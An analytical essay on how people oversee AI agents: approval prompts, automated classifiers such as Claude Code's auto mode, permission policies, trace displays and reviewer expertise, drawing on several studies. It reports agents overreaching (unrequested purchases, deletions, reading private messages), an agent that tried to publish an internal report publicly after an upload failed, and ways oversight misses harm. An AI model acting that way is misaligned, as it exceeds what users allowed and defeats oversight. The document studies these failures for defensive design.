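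A bare mark raises the reviewer's estimate of the danger but doesn't help them find it. Some bare marks are of little use because they could mean either more risk or less. *A Preliminary Study on Explaining Risk of Code Changes* (2026) added highlights to a code-review tool to show which parts of a change had most influenced a model's estimate of its risk. Of 55 pieces of user feedback, 48 were negative, with complaints about highlights on test files, automatically generated code and boilerplate, though the feedback came from volunteers, who may have been the most annoyed users. Some highlighted passages may also have been the model's reasons for considering the change safe.

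When a flag includes a reason, the reviewer knows what to look for. This helps because many people run checks that can't expose the fault. But the reason also narrows the search. GPT-4's review comments gave reasons, and the developers who read them added few findings of their own. Suppose a command both deletes shared data and sends a password to an outside server. A reviewer who would have found the password problem unaided may stop looking after reading a flag about the deletion. The reviewer will probably refuse the command, but may then approve a corrected version that still sends the password.

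Showing evidence with each flag does the most to reduce the work of checking, which matters because most flags are false. Investigating all 109 flags from the earlier example at half a minute each takes about 55 minutes. If each flag displays the deciding fact and the reviewer can read it in three seconds, the total falls to about five and a half minutes. Reviewers may also lose less patience with false alarms they can correctly dismiss in three seconds, although none of these experiments tested that.

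Experiments on AI answers support showing people evidence alongside the answers. In *Catch Me if You Search* (2025), web search results helped people detect false statements by a language model, though people who saw the results also rated the model less favourably. *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025) finds that people relied less on a wrong answer when its explanation contained inconsistencies, and suggests automatically detecting and highlighting them.

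Evidence can also wrongly reassure people. In an earlier study by Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues, one participant accepted a wrong answer because the display showed "supporting evidence for all the criteria that I can think of". Others accepted wrong answers because the agent's process looked reasonable. The study compared three summaries of a trace. People recognised 39% of wrong answers with a flowchart of the agent's steps, 52% with a short text linked to screenshots, and 65% with a checklist of requirements and assumptions. The ranking is tentative because the tasks differed between displays. The checklist also took the longest to use. One participant preferred it because it showed what the agent had been unable to find, while the other displays made the answer seem more certain than it was.

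A flag should show evidence that would look different if the action were harmful, and it should list any evidence that is missing. For example, "Could not determine which server this command uses" is a useful flag even though it doesn't identify a fault.

Unflagged actions also need a short note on what was checked. A green tick alone encourages reviewers to rely on a check whose limits they don't know. A note such as "Checked for deleted files; not checked for changes to databases" would show them what they still have to check themselves, though they might stop reading it over time.

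Another option is to change when people see the marks. *Using computer-aided detection in mammography as a decision support* describes a workstation that reveals a mark and its malignancy rating only where the reader asks about a location, so the reader has to suspect something first. Telling people to look for themselves before they consult the marks may not be enough. The film readers in Alberdi and colleagues' study received those instructions but still recalled only 21% of the cancers that the computer had left unmarked.

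## Choosing which actions people see and how they are shown

Nobody can examine everything an agent does, so the designer of a review process must choose which actions reach a person, whether that person judges single actions, batches, plans or the finished work, and how much of the trace appears on the screen. In the coding session, a designer could let fifty of the sixty actions run without a prompt, group most of the other ten into batches, and show the database's address beside the reset. A poor choice on one point can undo a good choice on another. For example, sending prompt 43 to the developer achieves little if the screen still shows only "Reset local test database".

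### Who decides what reaches a person

A system can use fixed rules to choose which actions people review, based on each action's impact. *Securing Computer-Use Agents* (2026) proposes that low-risk web navigation may need only a log and a check afterwards, while high-impact actions such as payments and deletions need a preview or explicit approval. The agent can also decide when to ask for review. According to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), Anthropic's measurements suggest that agents check in with their users more often as tasks become more complex. Neither method is sure to help at prompt 43. The agent treats the database as local, so it has no reason to ask, and a rule that exempts test databases would let the reset through.

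Whoever does the routing, each action runs, gets blocked or goes to a person. The share of harmful actions stopped is

B + A × r

Here B is the share of harmful actions that the router blocks, A is the share that it passes to a person, and r is the share of those passed actions that the person refuses. If the router passes on every harmful action (A = 1, B = 0), the share of harmful actions stopped is r.

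### One simulated day, three permission systems

Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, compared three ways of routing an assistant's actions. The study analysed data from 113 people in the United States who did not work in the software industry. Each supervised a simulated assistant through 18 scripted actions, such as sorting email and booking a ride to the airport. The user's tasks required eleven of the actions. The other seven, which Yan calls overreach, went beyond those tasks: phoning the airport to confirm a flight, adding $12 travel insurance, permanently deleting an old work timesheet, reading bank transactions, posting publicly about the trip, buying a $25 lounge pass, and reading private messages.

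One group approved or denied every action. In another, an AI model had reviewed the actions beforehand. The assistant carried out eight without asking and passed ten to the participant, including all seven cases of overreach. The last group wrote standing rules before the day began, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things, and accessing private information. Actions outside those four categories ran automatically.

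| | Approval of every action | Automated review | Own standing rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Participants** | 34 | 44 | 35 |
| **Prompts per person** | 18 | 10 | 10.9 |
| **Time spent on rules and decisions** | 142 s | 120 s | 129 s |
| **Overreach blocked without asking (B)** | 0% | 0% | 13% |
| **Overreach passed to the participant (A)** | 100% | 100% | 81% |
| **Overreach refused when asked (r)** | 60% | 54% | 33% |
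| **Overreach stopped overall** | 59.6% | 53.9% | 39.6% |

Standing rules gave the weakest protection, stopping 20 percentage points less overreach than approval of every action after adjustment (95% confidence interval 8 to 32 points). They also stopped 14 points less than automated review, but that difference was no longer statistically significant once Yan corrected for multiple comparisons. Of the required actions, 94% went through when participants had to approve each action and 97% did under automated review. Yan reports high completion under standing rules too, so no group was refusing everything.

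The rules did little because most postponed the decision. Participants chose "ask" for 114 of the 140 rules, "never" for 16 and "allow" for 10. When the assistant then asked about overreaching actions, they approved 133 of 199. Only 15 overreaching actions ran automatically under "allow".

Some of these approvals contradicted participants' earlier answers. In 56 cases, participants had said before the simulated day that the assistant should never do something similar, but later wrote an "ask" rule that covered the action. They approved 24 of these 56 actions when prompted.

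Choosing "ask" was reasonable. Most categories contained both useful and unwanted actions, so a flat "never" on spending would have blocked the airport ride along with the lounge pass. For private information, "never" would have blocked two unwanted actions and nothing useful. Even there, 23 of the 35 participants chose "ask", but they could not know in advance what the assistant would try.

### Why fewer prompts did not help

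As a good router should, automated review removed eight harmless prompts and kept every prompt about overreach, raising the share of prompts that deserved a refusal from 39% to 70%. With this shorter list, participants refused 54% of the overreaching actions, compared with 60% when they saw all eighteen actions. The difference is small for a study of this size, but there is no sign that the shorter list helped.

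A shorter list improves decisions only if the length of the list was making them worse. Participants in Yan's experiment saw eighteen prompts in two or three minutes, which left little time for fatigue or habituation. Anthropic's testers did worst after fifty or more prompts. Overreach was also not rare in Yan's experiment. The study therefore provides little evidence on whether a developer facing sixty prompts, one of them harmful, would do better with six.

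Participants with ten prompts also spent longer on each, about 12 seconds compared with 8, possibly only because the eight prompts they didn't see were quick ones. If they did use the extra time to think harder, it didn't lead them to refuse more.

Participants may have wanted what the assistant offered. Each prompt described the action in plain language, with the amount, recipient or data involved, so they rarely lacked a fact they needed, as the developer did at prompt 43. Under every system, between 84% and 100% of the people asked about the call to the airport approved it. They knew what it would do and still wanted it, so for most of them the call was not harmful. Excluding the call raises the refusal rates to 68% for approval of every action, 60% for automated review and 39% for standing rules, but doesn't change their order. Participants also had no real money or messages at stake,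 which makes it easier to approve a lounge pass.

### Who was asked under the standing rules

Participants with standing rules approved 67% of the overreach they were asked about, compared with 40% for participants who were asked about every action. The 67% leaves out people whose rule was "never" or "allow", because they saw no prompt, and people chose their rules based on what they wanted. For example, 15 of the 23 participants whose rule was "ask" (65%) let the assistant read their bank transactions. Another ten had said "never" to private information and would presumably have refused, and two had said "allow". Across all 35, the assistant read the transactions of 17 (49%), which shrinks the gap with participants who were asked about every action from 30 percentage points to 13.

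Across all seven kinds of overreach, the same correction lowers the figure for standing rules only from 67% to 60%, still 20 points above the 40% for approval of every action. Selection therefore explains some of the difference, but not most of it. Yan could not identify what caused the rest. Perhaps people who had written rules felt they had already dealt with the risk. Participants reported feeling about equally in control under all three systems, so how in control they felt did not indicate how well they were protected.

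Yan, the study's only author, had no access to an institutional ethics board, so the study had no formal ethics review. Participants gave informed consent, and the simulation involved no real accounts. Yan registered the main analyses in advance.

Assignment was only partly random. After the first 100 submissions, Yan assigned every new participant to the standing-rules group to enlarge it. The results are similar among the earlier, randomly assigned participants, where standing rules stopped 25 points less overreach than requiring approval of every action. But that sample has only 16 people with standing rules, compared with 34 and 44 in the other groups. Random assignment with equal odds would rarely produce such an uneven split, so some people may have abandoned the longer standing-rules procedure, and those who stayed could differ from those who left.

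Standing rules might work better if they were narrower. Yan suggests that after a user has approved several messages to one person, the system could offer a rule that allows messages to that person but still requires approval for new recipients. The user would have to confirm the rule, which matters because repeated approval may come from fatigue. Narrow rules also need software that can identify which rule applies. When Yan used a language model to sort 120 software tools into categories, a simulated "never" rule failed to stop 14% of the tools it should have covered and wrongly stopped 4% of the others.

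### Automated checks become the default

Anthropic has moved most decisions about which actions people review from people to software. In March 2026 it introduced auto mode as an option in Claude Code (Help Net Security, *Anthropic trims action approval loop, lets Claude Code make the call*, 2026). On 14 August auto mode became the default for new sessions on the Pro, Max and Team plans (Hall, *PSA*, 2026). People who had already chosen another default could keep it, and Enterprise customers still had to opt in. On 22 October Anthropic announced that auto mode would become the default in most of its other Claude apps the following week.

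The automated review in Yan's experiment passed suspicious actions to a person, whereas the classifier in Claude Code's auto mode blocks them. The agent then usually looks for a safer method or asks the user. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, Claude Code returns to manual approval. If Yan's model had blocked everything it was unsure about, it would have stopped all seven cases of overreach, but also three of the eleven required actions, including the ride to the airport. Blocking is therefore better suited to jobs the agent can do another way.

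The main evidence from real work is still Anthropic's comparison of flagged sessions. Serious unrequested harm occurred in 6.3% of those with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. The grading model scored each session from 0 to 10 for severity and separately for how explicitly the user had asked for the action. A severity score of 7 or more counted as serious, and leaking a company's entire source code scored 10. The rate was higher with manual approval at every severity level Anthropic tested, and the study of 1,053 testers found a difference in the same direction.

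Selection could still produce a gap of this size. Suppose that 63 of every 100,000 sessions are seriously harmful in both modes, and that the safety systems flag all of them. If the systems flag 1,000 of every 100,000 sessions with manual approval and 2,625 in auto mode, the harmful shares of flagged sessions are 6.3% and 2.4%, although the two modes are equally safe. Anthropic doesn't report how many sessions its systems flagged in each mode. The comparison could also understate auto mode's benefit, because it counts harm by session, and auto-mode sessions may contain more actions that could go wrong.

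The grading also adds uncertainty. If the grading model misses the same kinds of harm as the classifier, the results will understate harm in auto mode especially, because the classifier will already have stopped many of the harms the grading model can detect. In its account, Anthropic does not mention checking the grades against human judgement.

About half of the users of the command-line version had written allow-rules, which let certain actions run without a prompt, so some harmful actions in manual sessions may never have been shown to a person. Claude Code suspends the broadest of these rules in auto mode. Part of auto mode's benefit could therefore come from checking actions that would have skipped review in a manual session. That would still improve safety, but it wouldn't show that the classifier judges actions better than a person who looks at them.

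All of this evidence comes from Claude Code, as Anthropic acknowledges. The October change extends automated checks to people who use Claude for other work. Those users may be more like Yan's participants than like developers, and they may worry about messages and purchases rather than shell commands.

Some of Anthropic's customers have a person review certain actions. *Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026) describes three customers, all chosen by Anthropic. An engineer at Nuro, which develops self-driving technology, had built a router that approved about 90% of actions automatically and sent sensitive ones to a person. That would leave about six prompts in the coding session. He now uses auto mode but switches it off when the agent reviews a colleague's code on his behalf. A manager at Garner Health has set auto mode not to approve messages to other people, and an engineer at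 the software company Gusto checks every action by hand when the agent works on live infrastructure.

These users keep for themselves the actions whose mistakes would affect others, which is sensible because people easily neglect harm to others. But the rule works only if a person or some software recognises what an action touches. At prompt 43, both the developer and the router would need the database's address. Anthropic has made a similar improvement for commands that could discard unsaved changes to code. The classifier now receives the current state of the project's files before such a command runs.

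### Plans, batches and single actions

Claude Code users reject 39% of the plans they see but only 3% of requests to approve a single action. Anthropic presents this as a sign that people scrutinise plans more, but other explanations are also possible.

A plan contains more to object to. Suppose that a user dislikes 3% of individual steps and rejects any plan containing a step they dislike. If their objections to different steps are independent, they will reject a sixteen-step plan 39% of the time, because

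1 − 0.97¹⁶ ≈ 0.39

This user pays the same attention to every step in both cases.

People may also reject plans because of personal preference. A developer might reject the gift-card plan because it uses an unfamiliar library or leaves out refunds, neither of which is dangerous. Rejecting a plan wastes little work because the agent has not started, and the user may see it as a normal way to revise a draft. Refusing a single command interrupts work under way. Users who ask for a plan first may also have larger tasks, or more patience, than those who don't.

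Even a rejection based on taste suggests that the user read enough of the plan to dislike it. The 39% is therefore fair evidence that many people read plans, but only weakly supports the idea that they would notice a harmful step. A better test would hide the same harmful step in a plan for some users and in a single prompt for others, and compare how often each group caught it.

*When Should Users Check?* (2025) treats how often to interrupt users as a scheduling problem. It compares checks during a task with a single confirmation at the end, which it calls the dominant strategy in current systems. Salerno and colleagues report that the study's 48 participants preferred the checks along the way. This preference doesn't show that those checks catch more errors, though checking earlier can help.

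Suppose that each step has a probability q of going wrong, that every later step up to the next check is then wasted, and that redoing a step takes w minutes. If a check takes c minutes however many steps it covers, checking after every n steps costs about c ÷ n + q × w × n ÷ 2 minutes per step. The first term is the time spent checking, and the second is the expected waste. The total is lowest when

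n = √(2c ÷ (q × w))

With a half-minute check, one error in sixty steps and one minute to redo each step, n is about eight, so sixty steps would need seven or eight checks instead of sixty. The calculation assumes that a check finds any error in the batch and that the agent can redo the work. A reviewer has to check an action like the database wipe before it happens, even if the other steps are checked in batches.

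Batches are also a problem because one click covers actions that may have little in common. Twenty edits to the same page probably belong together. If the batch also includes the reset, the developer has to spot it among actions that look routine, and a single "approve all" button makes it easy to miss.

The unit matters for refusals too. If the developer refuses the reset at prompt 43, the agent could reasonably try to delete the same records one table at a time, since the developer has rejected one command without ruling out the goal. Salerno and colleagues recommend that permission systems distinguish refusing an action from refusing an approach. In an incident inside Anthropic, an upload to an internal drive failed, and the agent tried to publish the same report on a public code-sharing site instead. Auto mode blocked the attempt and asked the user how to proceed. If the user could refuse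 the approach by forbidding any copy outside the company, they would not depend on the classifier to recognise each new variation.

### How much of the trace to show

Showing more of the trace gives a reviewer more evidence, but also more to read. Of the 115 practitioners whom Salerno and colleagues surveyed, 67% said they check the agent's reasoning trace or logs, and 63% sometimes doubt that the agent is doing what it claims. People examine less when they respond to an approval prompt. About a third check which file it names, and a quarter concentrate on the command or title. The prompt may also omit important information. In *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*, 31 of 290 reports about agents and files involved prompts that showed a command without its effects.

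Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues ran three studies of how people use Magentic-UI's trace, each with twelve participants. In the first study, participants ran three tasks at the same time and could step in whenever they liked:

| Task | Attempts that ended in a wrong result |
|---|---|
| Add a pizza to an online basket | 1 of 9 |
| List a website's tuna appetisers in a file | 5 of 10 |
| Compare annual and daily tickets for an aquarium | 10 of 12 |

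These are failures of the person and the agent together, so they don't measure how well people detect errors, but the details show what participants overlooked. In six of the aquarium attempts, the agent couldn't find the youth price and estimated one. Only three participants noticed, and none of the three got the right answer. In the failed pizza order, the participant believed a log that recorded three items added to the basket, when the basket contained two. Reading the log more carefully could not have revealed that error.

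Participants found the trace long and repetitive. Many looked mainly at the final answer, or opened the details only if something seemed odd. This saves time but misses wrong answers that look plausible. One participant noticed that the agent was not using the aquarium's official website but trusted it anyway.

### A reasonable process and a wrong answer

The second study was the one that compared a flowchart, a short text with links and a checklist. Eight of the twelve participants had also taken part in the first study. Each person judged nine finished answers, three with each display, and two of every three were wrong. The published percentages imply these counts:

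| Display | Wrong answers recognised | Correct answers accepted | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Flowchart** | 9 of 23 | 11 of 12 | 391 s |
| **Text with links** | 12 of 23 | 10 of 12 | 390 s |
| **Checklist** | 15 of 23 | 12 of 12 | 525 s |

The best and worst displays differ by only six wrong answers, so the displays' ranking could change in a larger study. For some tasks, the researchers also counted "insufficient information" as correct. The recorded times include thinking aloud, so ordinary checks would probably be quicker.

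When participants explained why they had accepted a wrong answer, they most often said that the agent's process looked reasonable. One wrote that its steps "seem logical, so I would believe it is correct". But a flowchart showing that the agent looked up a price and then multiplied it looks the same whether the price was right or wrong. Even a person who inspects it closely learns only that the agent had a sensible plan, which barely changes the odds of a fault.

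But people also struggled when they couldn't see the agent's process. Some found the checklist disconnected from what the agent had done. They went back to the full trace eight times when using the checklist, compared with four times for the flowchart and twice for the text. Participants liked the full trace least on average, but the eight who ranked the displays for checking answers put it first because of its detail.

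### Faster, more confident and no more accurate

The third study tested the green ticks and red crosses, and people found errors faster with the marked trace but no more often. The researchers designed the new interface to combine the strengths of the earlier designs. It kept the full trace and linked each checklist item to the relevant text and screenshot. All twelve participants were new, and the researchers balanced the order of the two displays.

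The links from requirements to screenshots save time by shortening the search for evidence that a person already wants to see. Someone who wants to know where a ticket price came from can click on the requirement and go straight to the screenshot, without searching a long trace.

The marks don't show what evidence is missing. Because they followed the agent's own account, they repeated its errors. Participants often checked the arithmetic, or whether the text matched the screenshot, and missed an error elsewhere. One said they could verify individual facts but couldn't tell whether the agent had searched thoroughly enough. Better access to the agent's account makes it quicker to check but doesn't fill its gaps.

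The new interface also changed what people's confidence was worth. Participants rated how sure they were of each judgement on a scale from 1 to 7:

| | Ordinary trace | New interface |
|---|---|---|
| **Accepted a correct answer** | 5.1 | 4.7 |
| **Accepted a wrong answer** | 3.6 | 4.8 |
| **Rejected a wrong answer** | 3.5 | 4.2 |

With the ordinary trace, people who accepted a wrong answer were less confident than people who accepted a correct one. A team could have used that difference, for example by asking a colleague to check any answer accepted with low confidence. The difference disappeared with the new interface, which showed a tidy list of requirements, each linked to something on the screen. One participant reasoned that the steps, requirements and assumptions all made sense, so the result was probably correct.

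The estimates are rough because there were so few participants. The rise in confidence for wrongly accepted answers has a standardised effect size of 0.85, usually considered large, but its 95% confidence interval runs from 0.01 to 1.88. The effect on accuracy is 0.18, with an interval from −0.52 to 0.94, so the interface could have made people somewhat less accurate or considerably more accurate. The gain in speed when people found an error is also uncertain, since its interval includes zero.

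Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues suggest that the trace also show what the agent did not do, such as sources it never opened and searches that found nothing useful. For the aquarium, the trace could include the line "Youth price not found; estimated". For the database reset, it could include "Address not checked". Ideally, that line would come from software that inspects the command independently, because an agent that mistakes the database for a local one won't flag the address as uncertain.

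## Whether expertise protects reviewers

Whether experience helps a reviewer depends on what they have experience with. A developer who knew every server on the team's network might refuse the reset at prompt 43 as soon as they saw the address. But after several hundred sessions with the agent, the same developer might approve it faster than a beginner would, because every earlier reset was harmless.

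Three colleagues could have been at the keyboard that afternoon. A database administrator who has never used a coding agent is skilled in the task, so she knows that such a command takes its address from a settings file. A web developer who has used the agent in hundreds of sessions is familiar with it and has seen it make bold assumptions after a failed test. The team's lead is professionally responsible for the outcome, since she will have to explain any lost data to everyone who uses the server. One person can have all three advantages, but having one doesn't guarantee having the others.

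A skilled reviewer should be better at choosing what to check, because he knows what could go wrong and what evidence would reveal it. Reviewers who are responsible for the outcome should also check more often, because they bear more of the loss from a bad decision. Familiarity with the agent might lead the web developer to concentrate on its known weaknesses, or to stop checking because he so rarely finds anything.

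### Commanders who considered one option

Practice makes experts quick, but a quick decision is not necessarily a careless one, so speed alone does not make experts poor reviewers. In 1986 the psychologist Gary Klein and two colleagues published a study of fire-crew commanders, who often have to act before they can compare plans. The researchers expected each commander to narrow the choice to two options and weigh them, but the commanders usually thought of only one, which was enough.

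Klein calls this a recognition-primed decision. The fire resembles others the commander has seen, which brings a course of action to mind. The commander then imagines carrying it out in this building. If it would work, the commander gives the order. If it has a flaw, the commander adjusts it, and moves on to the next most plausible option only if no easy adjustment would fix it.

Kahneman and Klein, in *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009), describe a similar skill in nurses who care for newborn babies. Some nurses could tell that a baby was developing a dangerous infection before the blood test came back positive, though at first they couldn't explain how. Researchers went through particular cases with them and drew up a list of the signs they had noticed. Some were not yet in the medical literature, and a few were the opposite of the signs in adults. Kahneman and Klein adopt Herbert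 Simon's definition of such skill: "Intuition is nothing more and nothing less than recognition."

A designer who treats a quick approval as a failed review would misjudge these experts. Evans and Stanovich can account for them more easily, because they accept that Type 1 (automatic) processing can be right. Kahneman and Klein fit recognition-primed decisions into the same scheme, with an automatic process bringing the option to mind and a deliberate one testing it by imagining the result.

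The one option a fire commander considers tends to be good because it comes from the commander's own memory of fires. When a developer reviews an agent's action at a permission prompt, the option comes from the agent, and the developer recognises only that it looks normal. The developer still has to imagine what the command would do on this particular system, and can easily skip that step.

### What reviewers get a chance to learn

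Kahneman had spent much of his career on faulty intuitions and Klein on successful ones. They expected to disagree about experts, but settled on two conditions for trusting a professional's quick judgement. Applied to agents, their argument would run:

1. Quick judgements deserve trust only where regular cues indicate what is going on.
2. The person must also have had the chance to learn those cues, through long practice with quick and clear feedback.
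3. People who review agents' actions have regular cues and the chance to learn them.
4. So the quick approvals of experienced reviewers deserve trust.

Kahneman and Klein argue for the first two premises. The third is the doubtful one.

Agents give reviewers some regular cues. Commands that delete whole folders look much the same everywhere, and the length of a run can be informative. One developer told Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu that after half an hour to an hour, the agent starts doing things he never asked for. The agent's tone is less useful. Another developer said that the agent is wrong about its own reasons about 10% of the time but still sounds very confident. Cues can also go out of date, because an agent's habits may change with the next model. An attacker who plants instructions can choose the cues that the reviewer sees.

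Developers get poor feedback on their decisions to approve or refuse actions. A refused action never runs, so the developer doesn't find out whether it would have done harm. An approved action may do harm that appears weeks later and affects somebody else. Harmful actions may also be too rare to learn from. If one action in 1,000 is harmful, a developer who reviews sixty actions a day, 200 days a year, will see twelve harmful ones a year and hear about only some of them. Kahneman and Klein warn that professionals become overconfident when feedback on their failures is "delayed, sparse, and ambiguous".

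People can even learn the wrong lesson from feedback. Kahneman and Klein use the psychologist Robin Hogarth's term "wicked environment" for settings where this happens. Hogarth's best example is an early twentieth-century doctor with a gift for sensing which patients were about to develop typhoid. He checked by feeling their tongues, and because he didn't wash his hands, he infected them and made his predictions come true. Prompt 43 describes a milder case. The reset clears the leftover records, so the failing test passes within a minute, and the developer appears to have been right to approve.

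The conditions apply to particular judgements rather than to whole professions. Kahneman and Klein call this fractionated expertise and believe it is the rule. An auditor may be skilled with accounts receivable and poor at spotting fraud, and weather forecasters predict temperature better than hail. Reviewing an agent divides up in the same way:

| Judgement | Are the cues regular? | How soon does the developer learn the answer? |
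|---|---|---|
| Will this command run? | Yes | Within seconds |
| Will this edit make the test pass? | Mostly | Within minutes |
| Will this design be easy to maintain? | Partly | After months |
| Will this action damage something that isn't on the screen? | Only if the prompt shows the relevant fact | Late or never |

A developer who is right all day about commands and tests has good reason to trust those judgements, but that trust doesn't extend to the last row, and the developer can't tell this from how confident they feel. Kahneman and Klein found no sign that people, even experts, can reliably tell their sound intuitions from their faulty ones.

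Kahneman and Klein's article also supports using software such as Anthropic's classifier in some cases. They conclude that algorithms clearly outperform people in two situations: when cues are too weak for people to use consistently, and when cues are so strong that people fail only through lapses of attention. Bored testers reviewing clearly dangerous commands are in the second situation. But Kahneman and Klein want people to keep supervising the algorithm in case conditions change, and the supervisor of a reliable classifier gets even less practice than the person it replaced.

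### Seventeen developers and their shortcuts

Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu of Microsoft interviewed 17 developers in July and August 2025 about how they oversee coding agents. Thirteen had programmed for at least seven years, and twelve used agents every day. The researchers recruited participants through professional contacts, and twelve of the 17 also worked at Microsoft. They spent about an hour with each developer, asking what they do before, during and after a run, and then sorted the answers into themes.

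The developers did much of their oversight before the agent started. They wrote standing instructions, listed things the agent must never delete, drew up plans with it and split the work into small pieces. *The Work Behind Delegation* (2026) describes developers who do the same and also write down "non-goals", things the agent should leave alone. A non-goal such as "do not change any shared database" would at least have given the developer a reason to ask, at prompt 43, whether the agent was about to change one.

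Few of the seventeen watched the agent as it worked. They relied mainly on reviewing the finished work, and they used four shortcuts to get through it:

| Shortcut | What it replaces | How the reset at prompt 43 gets through |
|---|---|---|
| Trusting the plan | Reading what the agent did | The plan was sound, and the reset was never in it |
| Trusting the tests | Reading the code | The tests pass because the reset worked |
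| Skimming summaries and changes | Reading them in full | "Reset local test database" looks routine |
| Trusting the agent on unfamiliar ground | Knowing the technology | A developer new to databases has no reason to object |

One developer said of the agent's steps between plan and result, "I don't care what it does in between." Another argued that if people took full responsibility for the test cases, nobody would need to look at the code.

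Dhanorkar and colleagues argue that these are "not lazy shortcuts but necessary adaptations". Agents produce more than anyone can read, and each correction means another review, because the agent may have changed other things too. The developers also varied their effort with the stakes. One let the agent "run wild" on prototypes. Another, whose code had to fit into a larger system, said, "I read every single line. I approve every single line." This is roughly how people would behave if they weighed the effort of a check against the loss it could prevent.

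At first, one researcher saw the shortcuts as risky and another saw them as ways of coping. They resolved this by looking again at why developers used them, but those reasons don't show how many faults a shortcut lets through. The interviews couldn't measure that, so "good enough" is the developers' own estimate.

Using several shortcuts together is riskier than it looks because they can all miss the same mistake. Suppose that each of three checks misses 30% of harmful actions. If their misses were independent, only 2.7% of harmful actions would get past all three (0.3 × 0.3 × 0.3). If all three rely on the same false assumption, the figure stays at 30%. The plan, the summary and often the tests all come from the agent, so if it mistakes a remote database for a local one, the error may appear in all of them. One developer gave two different agents the same prompt and felt safer when they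 agreed, but agreement helps only if the agents don't share the mistake. According to Kahneman and Klein, people's confidence depends more on how well the information fits together than on how good it is, so flimsy, repetitive evidence makes them overconfident.

Trusting the agent in an area the developer doesn't know is a different kind of shortcut, because the developer has no better option. One of the seventeen had shipped a feature in Go, a language he had not known a month earlier. "I reviewed every line and they looked legit," he said, though he admitted that he was no judge of Go. He was an experienced programmer and a conscientious reviewer, but he didn't know Go well enough to review this code.

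Using agents may also weaken that knowledge. One developer in the interviews found it hard even to change a font size because the agent had written the code. In *Hedwig*'s survey, 12 of 21 respondents worried about losing their understanding of their own code, though 20 of the 21 had programmed for at least eight years.

### How habits change with use

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) tracks how people's oversight of Claude Code changes as they use it more. People with fewer than 50 sessions let every action run without approval in about 20% of their sessions. By 750 sessions, the share was over 40%. Interruptions also rose, from 5% of turns among people with about ten sessions to around 9% among more experienced users. (A turn is the stretch of work that follows one instruction.)

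Anthropic interprets the two trends as a change in how users supervise the agent. New users approve each action, so they have little need to interrupt. Experienced users let the agent run and step in when something looks wrong. This would be the kind of expertise Klein admires, but the same figures could arise without anyone becoming more watchful. Suppose people interrupt 1% of turns when they approve each action and 21% when they don't, regardless of experience. If the share of turns without approval doubles from 20% to 40%, the overall interruption rate rises from 5% to 9%, as observed.

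The reasons for interrupting are also mostly unrelated to danger. In a sample of 500,000 interruptions, which Claude itself classified, the most common reason was to supply missing technical context or corrections (32%), followed by the agent being slow, stuck or excessive (17%). Other users had got enough help, wanted to take the next step themselves or had changed their minds about the task. Stopping a dangerous action was not among the listed reasons, though some of the corrections may have prevented harm. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* is more sceptical than Anthropic and concludes that experienced users don't intervene much more often.

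Anthropic itself offers other explanations. Experienced users may take on harder tasks, which need more input, and the product then started everyone on manual approval. The data also cover only people who signed up after 19 September 2025. Anyone who reached 750 sessions before the report appeared in February had averaged about five a day, and such heavy users may have differed from the rest from the start. Among Anthropic's own staff, interventions fell from 5.4 to 3.3 per session between August and December 2025, while success on the hardest tasks doubled. A more capable agent would produce both changes even if its users had learned nothing.

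For a later Anthropic report, *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026), a model read about 400,000 Claude Code sessions and rated how well each user seemed to understand the task. An accountant who had never used Python could be rated an expert if she knew exactly which accounting rules a script had to enforce. The model counted a session as a verified success if the user seemed to have achieved their aim and there was firm evidence of it, such as passing tests.

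| | Rated novice | Rated more skilled |
|---|---|---|
| **Verified success, all sessions** | 15% | 28–33% (intermediate and above) |
| **Verified success after the session ran into trouble** | 4% | 15% (expert) |
| **Abandoned after running into trouble** | 19% | 5–7% (everyone above novice) |

A coding job made much less difference, with verified success in 30% of sessions for people in software occupations and 26% for others. Knowing what the result should look like seems to matter more than knowing how to program, which fits the idea that skill helps reviewers decide what to check. But the comparison is partly circular, because the model rated users' expertise by what they asked Claude to verify and how often they corrected it, so users who checked well were more likely to count as experts. A session could also count as a success if the tests passed, even if it wiped the team's database.

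In the same report, an instruction from an expert set off about twelve actions, compared with five from a novice. If people who have used the tool longer also set off more actions per instruction, their nine interruptions per 100 turns would come to 0.75 per 100 actions, compared with 1 per 100 for beginners. Experienced users would then interrupt more turns but let more actions pass between interruptions. This is only a possibility, because it combines two different measures of experience, expertise and time using the tool.

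### Radiologists given wrong advice

Medical researchers can compare beginners and experts on the same cases when the right answers are known. Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, in *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, the standard scale for how suspicious a breast image looks. Each mammogram came with a suggested rating, presented as an AI system's. The first ten suggestions were correct, to give the radiologists a reason to trust the system, and twelve of the next forty were wrong.

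| Radiologists | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when it was wrong | Percentage points lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Inexperienced** | 79.7% | 19.8% | 59.9 |
| **Moderately experienced** | 81.3% | 24.8% | 56.5 |
| **Very experienced** | 82.3% | 45.5% | 36.8 |

Experience made almost no difference to the radiologists' accuracy when the advice was right. When it was wrong, the most experienced radiologists were right more than twice as often as the least experienced, but they still got most of those cases wrong. The figures imply that, over all forty cases, the three groups were right about 62%, 64% and 71% of the time, from least to most experienced. Someone who copied every suggestion would have been right 70% of the time, so only the most experienced group did better, by about one percentage point.

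Inexperienced radiologists were also significantly more likely than either of the other groups to follow the AI when it made a case look more serious than it was. But the experiment had no readings without an AI suggestion, so some of the drop could reflect harder cases. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review of AI in clinical reasoning, adds that the AI was simulated. The results measure how radiologists respond to advice they believe comes from an AI, rather than how any real product performs.

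Experts did better still in a small study of brain scans, *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*. Nine readers judged 20 scans with and without AI. In some scans the AI had marked a harmless feature, such as a funnel-shaped widening of a blood vessel, as an aneurysm. Inexperienced readers rated these scans as unremarkable in 19 of 30 readings without the AI but only 7 of 30 with it. For moderately experienced readers the count fell from 18 to 14, and for very experienced readers it stayed at 19.

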